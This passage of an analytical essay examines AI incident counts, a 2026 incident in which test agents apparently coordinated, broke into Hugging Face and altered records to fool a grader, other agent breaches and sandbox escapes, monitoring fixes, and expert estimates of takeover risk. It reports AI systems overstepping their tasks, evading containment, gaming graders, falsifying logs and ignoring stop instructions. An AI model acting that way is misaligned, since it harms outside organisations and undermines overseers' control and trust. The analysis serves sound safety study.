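This doesn't establish that AI became safer. Many of the incidents had nothing to do with ChatGPT, and a robotaxi's exposure is measured by the distance it drives. Weekly users are a poor measure for agents, since one customer can run hundreds of them. The database also counts a fatal crash and a college ceremony where an AI name-reader skipped some graduates as one incident each.

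Changes in reporting could account for the whole rise. Suppose journalists and editors caught 10 percent of all incidents in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, because AI had become a bigger story. The true numbers would then be about 2,330 and 2,410, a rise of only 4 percent. The total would also overstate the rise in accidents if misuse made up a growing share of the entries. If that share was 40 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025, recorded accidents rose by 29 percent, while all entries rose by 55 percent.

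As with air travel, the total number of incidents can rise while the rate per use falls, if use grows fast enough. In the table, the total still rises by 55 percent. The rate better shows whether developers are making each use safer, but the total matters more to someone worried about a catastrophe anywhere in the world.

In a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, 8 percent of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that had incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent. This is consistent with heavy users having more failures while the typical organisation is no worse off, though the organisations decided for themselves what to report.

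Tests give the clearest incident rates because the testers know how many runs they made. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If each action came from a different run, about 16 percent of runs had one, with a margin of error from roughly 10 to 23 percent. No such figure exists for agents in ordinary use, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

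In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents in isolated environments, without the safeguards in its customers' versions, to see their full abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

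According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers.

The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

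The agents had worked out the required answers early on, but they had inferred from a published paper that an automated grader would also check how they found those answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the agents' methods, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. One held back until another agent sent it a message that it took for authorisation. A few refused to take part. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

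The investigation was unusually open but not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models for the work, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records.

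OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. This is the main finding that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes from the technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance of the messages |
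| 27 June | An alert led staff to the agents' messages | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the break-in of 11–13 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

### Missing research, unused precautions or haste

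Missing research explains part of what happened. Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, has troubled researchers for at least a decade, and OpenAI acknowledges that all current frontier language models still do it. When the company reviewed the training of the main model involved, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of them. The agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals is a newer problem, and OpenAI is building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

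Known precautions would also have helped. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it knew about the agents' actions to improve the monitors.

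OpenAI also found that the software and instructions in the normal version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. If a hundredfold cut had applied equally to every agent, about 7 would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. Seven agents might have achieved little, because the group relied on sharing discoveries.

The evidence of haste is weaker. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it found that agents had taken over one of its services, which looks hurried in retrospect. But its report mentions no deadline or commercial pressure, and Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, not the company's decisions. An investigator would need internal messages and schedules to tell whether anyone felt rushed.

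The distinction between a lack of research and a failure to use existing precautions is also somewhat blurred. Extending monitors to every test takes engineers and computing power, and OpenAI has since committed significantly more computing power to it. The incident supports the claim that too little safety effort leads to accidents if that effort includes this kind of work. The support is weaker if safety effort includes only the search for new methods, because existing methods would probably have prevented the attack or cut it short.

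### Other cases

Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that three Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, with some break-ins as early as April. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. A model that reliably kept to its task might have stopped once inside a real organisation's network. But correctly configured tests would have prevented the harm whatever the model did, so this was mainly a failure to apply a known precaution.

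An OpenAI agent also accessed non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company took 84 days to notify the Australian government. Regardless of how the agent got access, reporting an incident promptly doesn't require new research. In another case from July, an Anthropic model being tested sent a made-up tip to a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The site's spam filter caught the tip, and Anthropic didn't discover the incident until 28 September.

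Products in everyday use fail for more varied reasons. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler shortly after its developer, xAI, relaxed filters that had been working.

Missing knowledge better explains two cases from 2026. A 16-year-old hiker near Vancouver had to be rescued from the base of a cliff after Claude gave him a descent route that didn't exist. Developers can make such fabrications rarer but can't yet eliminate them. An agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, even though she told it to stop. Improving capability might fix the first kind of failure without separate safety work, but it is less likely to fix the second, because an instruction to stop is already easy to understand.

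### Whether these were ordinary security failures

Some observers think little about the summer's break-ins was specific to AI. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine sympathetic to technological progress, point out that OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating. The company then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, switched off its standard safeguards and put them in a poorly secured environment. The writers compare such tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype until something fails. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

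Security professionals have made a narrower version of this argument. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance, and the warning signs that OpenAI missed.

The comparison with test flights is only partly apt, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. The good behaviour of commercial products is also only limited reassurance if developers run their most capable models internally before release, with fewer safeguards. And a badly secured program doesn't normally search for a way to escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

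The attack required both a failure of alignment and a failure of security. It would not have happened if the agents had kept to their task or if their environment had been secure. Suppose agents try to escape in 20 percent of tests and succeed in 10 percent of those attempts. They then escape in 2 percent of tests, and halving either rate halves the escapes. If a more capable model succeeds in 40 percent of its attempts, it escapes in 8 percent of tests, even though it tries no more often.

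In July 2026, improving security probably took less effort than making models that don't try to escape. That may change, because developers have to keep improving barriers as models get better at finding flaws, while a model that doesn't try to escape is safe even behind a weak barrier.

### What developers changed

OpenAI shut down the internal model that had driven the attack and ran no reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Monitors must now read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can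 establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

OpenAI also reportedly moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety monitoring. That would be about the same share for monitoring alone as Anthropic had spent on all safety work in its sample week, which was 6 percent of research compute, though the figures may not be comparable. OpenAI kept its commercial products running during the slowdown, and its Mark Chen said the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot and take ourselves far off the frontier".

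Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work in November.

Incidents continued after the first changes. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training of its most capable models. According to the AI Incident Database, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit flaws in Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff in late October. Trajectory said the models were publicly available, so AI developers'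 new internal rules may not protect people from tests that other firms run.

Neither these incidents nor an autumn without incidents would be enough to show whether the changes worked. If serious escapes had been happening once every two months on average and nothing had changed, the chance of none in the next two months would still be e^(−1), or 37 percent. The chance of none in six months would be 5 percent.

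Better monitoring also makes the record look worse. If developers used to notice 30 percent of escapes and now notice 90 percent, the number they record would rise by half even if the actual number fell by half. A pause in training makes the record look better, because agents that aren't running can't escape, but incidents could return at the old rate when training resumed.

The date an incident becomes known can also mislead. The Philadelphia tip happened in July, before most of the changes, but became known in the autumn. A fair comparison would sort incidents by when they happened, divide them by the number of agent-hours, and adjust for how closely the developer was looking. Developers could publish the figures needed for this comparison, which would be one of the better real-world tests of whether more safety effort reduces accidents.

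### From small accidents to large ones

In 1931 the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich claimed that for every workplace accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Such ratios are a useful warning only if large and small accidents have the same causes, as they did with the stuck valves in Ohio and Pennsylvania. But the personal injury record at BP's Texas City refinery was improving before an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Slips and falls were a poor guide to the danger from the refinery's chemical processes.

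The same problem affects AI incidents. A thousand false citations in court filings are weak evidence about loss of control. Cases of agents breaking out of tests are much closer to what people fear, but they have been few and have done little damage.

Even when large and small accidents do share their causes, extrapolation is hazardous. Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the number of accidents that cost at least x is

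N(x) = N₀ · (x/x₀)^(−a)

where N₀ is the number that cost at least x₀, and a describes how quickly large accidents become rare. Suppose there have been 100 accidents that each cost at least $100,000. The table gives the number that would cost at least $1 billion over a similar period, if exposure and the systems stayed the same.

| a | Expected accidents of $1 billion or more | Probability of at least one |
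|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

With 100 accidents, a statistician could estimate a to within about 20 percent. If the estimate were 1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, which would put the probability anywhere from 6 percent to 0.16 percent. The range is 40-fold even if one generously assumes that the formula holds exactly and the accidents are a fair sample. More capable systems could also change the curve by making large accidents more common relative to small ones.

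People who see the Hugging Face attack as a sign of worse to come therefore rely more on how it happened than on the number of incidents. One of the three outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot" and thinks current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. The attack had several elements of such an incident. Hundreds of agents divided up work that nobody had assigned, continued after noting that it was not allowed, and tried to falsify their own records to deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in about 7 percent of the records they checked.

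The Breakthrough Journal article objects that people have extrapolated from such tests far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen the behaviour. Some elements of a catastrophe were indeed missing. The agents were still trying to pass a test, OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and much of the activity ended when their runs did. A lasting loss of control would require systems that keep operating after people try to shut them down.

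One later episode came slightly closer to that. On 19 July, during another test, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the same internal service. OpenAI shut them out within days. How strong the warning is depends on whether greater capability would supply what was missing, and we can't tell that from the number of small accidents or the damage they caused.

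## What experts estimate, and how the estimates depend on safety effort

Small AI accidents can't show how likely a catastrophe is, so many people rely on expert judgement. Thousands of AI researchers have given an overall probability of disaster. A few specialists have also estimated how that probability changes with the care developers take, which bears more directly on whether neglecting safety research raises the risk.

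### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents to its standard question estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no time limit and covers misuse as well as accidents, so a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI's help would count.

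AI Impacts ran the first survey in 2016, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results. Respondents answered a different question about risk, which was how good or bad the long-run effect would be if machines came to outperform people at every task. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. About 47 percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority.

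In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, and 1,321 of them answered the standard question. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median ranged from 5 to 10 percent depending on the wording.

AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (about 10 percent) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the standard question had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent.

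The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent even when few people change their minds. Across all three wordings in the latest edition, 51 percent of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10 percent. If 2 in every 100 respondents had switched to an estimate below 10 percent, the overall median would have been below 10 percent.

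In the same edition, 72 percent of respondents wanted more safety research. When asked about speed, 34 percent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29 percent if it kept its current pace, and 34 percent if it developed more slowly. If similar people answered both questions, most of those who wanted more safety research did not prefer a slower pace, because 34 is less than half of 72.

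These answers predate the break-ins of 2026. AI Impacts also thinks its sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the sample is drawn from.

### Why a single probability says little about the claim

A researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent has, in effect, averaged over futures with more and less safety effort. Three researchers could reach that answer with opposite views about what safety effort does:

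| Researcher | Risk with little safety effort | Risk with a lot of safety effort | Chance of little effort | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 1 in 3 | 10% |
| B | 10% | 10% | any | 10% |
| C | 5% | 20% | 2 in 3 | 10% |

Researcher A accepts that the risk of AI accidents rises when safety research gets less effort than capability research, and researcher B rejects this. Researcher C thinks safety research makes companies so much bolder that it does more harm than good. All three would give AI Impacts the same estimate.

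Changes in estimates over time are just as hard to interpret. If A came to think that little safety effort was as likely as a lot, her answer would rise to 12.5 percent, even though she had learned nothing new about AI systems.

The 72 percent who want more safety research come closer to endorsing the claim, because they are judging the value of extra effort. But some may want it for the sake of more reliable products or better protection against misuse, and nobody asked them how much they expected it to reduce the risk.

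### Estimates for different levels of effort

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts, the largest group to give estimates under two levels of safety effort. They took part in a Delphi study in late 2025, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. They assessed 24 risks over the same five-year period, first assuming business as usual and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

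The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but only 5 stayed above 10 percent with mitigations.

This fits the idea that precautions reduce risk, but it only weakly supports the claim about research. The 24 risks include unemployment, environmental harm and weapons, and the mitigations needn't involve any new research. The count also depends on the threshold. A risk that fell from 11 to 9 percent would be removed from the count, as would one that fell from 40 to 9, and the experts judged all 24 more than 5 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. Also, few people asked to imagine sensible mitigations would say that they made no difference.

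The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his models, has given estimates specific to losing control of AI. Its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offered tentative proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan (2026) describes the group's worked example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The example covers the same takeoff period as his model of three racing companies. At full speed, that period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

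The alternative is a regime based on safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system won't cause unacceptable harm. Outside assessors estimate the risk from each company, and the government caps that risk. The probability of catastrophe then falls to about 40 percent. In both scenarios there are three leading companies, and the regime has to keep the leading country ahead of its closest rival.

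The group still expects so much risk partly because it thinks current knowledge of alignment is poor. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

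In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, also published estimates for different levels of safety effort. With almost no safety effort, his estimate is 75 percent. This matches the AI Futures Project's figure, but that figure is for development at full speed, so the agreement is weaker than it looks.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and later led safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave his estimates in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He thinks that if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth and people can't stop them.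 He expects realistic policies to lower the risk but leave it "exceptionally high".

Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He also expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, which would leave less time to find a remedy. He thinks the Hugging Face attack developed much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles or aim for complete control.

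He gives no number for the risk under realistic policies, so readers can't tell from his lectures how much difference those policies would make. A remaining risk of 40 percent and one of 25 percent could both count as exceptionally high. If the risk started at 50 percent, lowering it to 40 percent would mean cutting the cumulative hazard by 26 percent, and lowering it to 25 percent would mean cutting the hazard by 58 percent.

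### From 75 to 40 percent

The AI Futures Project's two probabilities can be converted into cumulative hazard by turning the earlier formula around:

H = −ln(1 − P)

A probability of 75 percent gives H = −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39, and a probability of 40 percent gives H = −ln(0.60) ≈ 0.51. The hazard therefore falls by 63 percent when the probability falls by 47 percent.

The conversion also helps people who think 75 percent is far too high. They can ask what the same 63 percent cut would do to their own estimate:

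| Probability at full speed | Cumulative hazard | Probability after the same cut |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 4% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2% |

Two people can therefore disagree widely about the danger and still agree about how much a policy would help.

The regime changes the speed of development as well as safety effort, because a company that exceeds its risk cap has to slow down or stop. To use the estimate in his model, Gan had to assume a cause for the fall, and he attributed all of it to a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continued with its usual 5 percent of computing power. On that assumption, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and safety's share of computing power doesn't need to rise.

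A different division fits the two probabilities equally well. The delay alone could have cut H from 1.39 to 0.83, a probability of 56 percent, and greater or better-directed safety effort could have cut the probability the rest of the way to 40 percent. The worked example therefore supports giving safety research more time relative to capability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a larger safety share at the same speed.

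The 40 percent estimate may also rest on too optimistic a view of the regime itself. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's own blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on much as before with official approval. Westover adds that rules about deployment wouldn't stop dangers that arise earlier, such as the theft of a company's research.

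Dean and Larsen, who also worked on the August proposals, are more pessimistic about a different policy. They estimate that moving compute away from capability research, with a cap of 15 percent from January 2027, would delay the most rapid progress by about a year, but they think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Taken literally, that means a risk above 50 percent even with the delay, which is hard to reconcile with the 40 percent figure. The policies differ, but the gap suggests that the group's numbers are rough.

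### Who gives the estimates

Estimates vary widely between groups. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the median audience member put the risk at between 40 and 60 percent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that much of the difference came from who chose to attend. Among 59 people from the AI safety and existential-risk communities who answered a survey before a 2026 summit, the median was 25 percent.

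Estimates from inside the AI companies are often high. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

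These estimates depend partly on who is asked, which makes them hard to interpret. People who fear AI are more likely to go into safety research, so a high average among safety researchers partly reflects why they chose the field, though they have also spent the most time on the problem. Researchers who are paid to improve capabilities have a motive to believe their work is safe.

The AI Impacts surveys cover a much broader group, but their results also depend on who replies. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15 percent of those invited to the 2023 edition had responded, and that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts pays respondents to encourage replies, but the latest response rate was even lower, at about 10 percent, and nobody knows what the other 90 percent think. If 51 percent of those who replied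 would give at least a 10 percent risk, but only 20 percent of those who didn't reply would, the figure for everyone invited would be about 23 percent.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, answers also depend on how a question is framed, so the group asks about some topics in several ways. It tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer. In the latest edition of its survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 when asked about the automation of every occupation. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

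Very small probabilities are even harder to estimate reliably. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. The median was about 750,000 times lower when people had to give odds in the form "1 in X".

Only a handful of specialists have estimated risk at different levels of effort, though they have thought about the question for longer than a survey allows. They work in a small field and read one another's work, so they may share mistaken assumptions, for instance about how much AI can help with alignment. If they do, their estimates could all be wrong even when they agree closely.

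Familiar numbers can also spread without much fresh thought. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked a wide range of general-purpose language models AI Impacts' standard question several times each and collected 3,220 valid answers. The models' estimate of 10 percent matches the latest median among human researchers. But the models were trained on human writing, in which 10 percent is a common estimate, so the match is a poor reason to trust the number more.

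### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Weather forecasters learn by comparing thousands of their forecasts with the actual weather, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Christiano himself says that there is no quantitative model or set of similar events to rely on, so any number is a subjective opinion.

Even waiting for the outcome wouldn't settle much. Suppose two equally credible forecasters put the chance of a takeover within three years at 50 percent and 1 percent. Three safe years would make the second forecaster only about twice as credible as the first, because the first also gave a safe outcome a 50 percent chance. If developers had slowed down during those years, nobody would learn what would have happened at full speed.

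Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April. Results on questions like this are better evidence of how well someone judges capabilities than of how well they judge the chance of losing control of a system that doesn't exist yet.

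In a Svenska Dagbladet survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, while others called it low. A third group said that too little is known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also rejects percentages, but because he thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

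A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal criticizes the practice of quoting a probability of doom. Its two writers disclaim any special knowledge of AI, but they have spent years studying predictions of environmental catastrophe. They want people to examine concrete routes to disaster, and the assumptions behind them, before accepting numbers that look precise. As an example, they cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They object that an AI with that much hidden industry could presumably also build more warheads.

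This is a good objection to estimates that lack a detailed account of what would happen. It applies less to Christiano, who spent one of his lectures on how a takeover could unfold. The essay also calls misalignment incoherent, because people use the word both for models that obey harmful instructions and for models that disobey harmless ones. Under the definitions used here, the first is misuse and the second can be an accident. Christiano's question doesn't depend on the word, since people could tell whether they could still stop an AI system.

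The case for using such probabilities is that decisions about AI already depend on them, even when nobody states them. In Jones's baseline, a 1 percent risk of extinction justifies spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year on safety, while a 0.1 percent risk justifies no spending. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to choose a budget. Giving numbers also reveals disagreements, because one minister might use "a serious risk" to mean 2 percent and another to mean 50 percent.

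Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but he thought a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He used the number to argue for caution, and it doesn't have to be exact for that purpose, because some precautions would be justified whether the chance was 1 percent or 50 percent. Choosing between a larger safety budget and a slower pace of development is harder, because it depends on how much each would lower the risk on its own.
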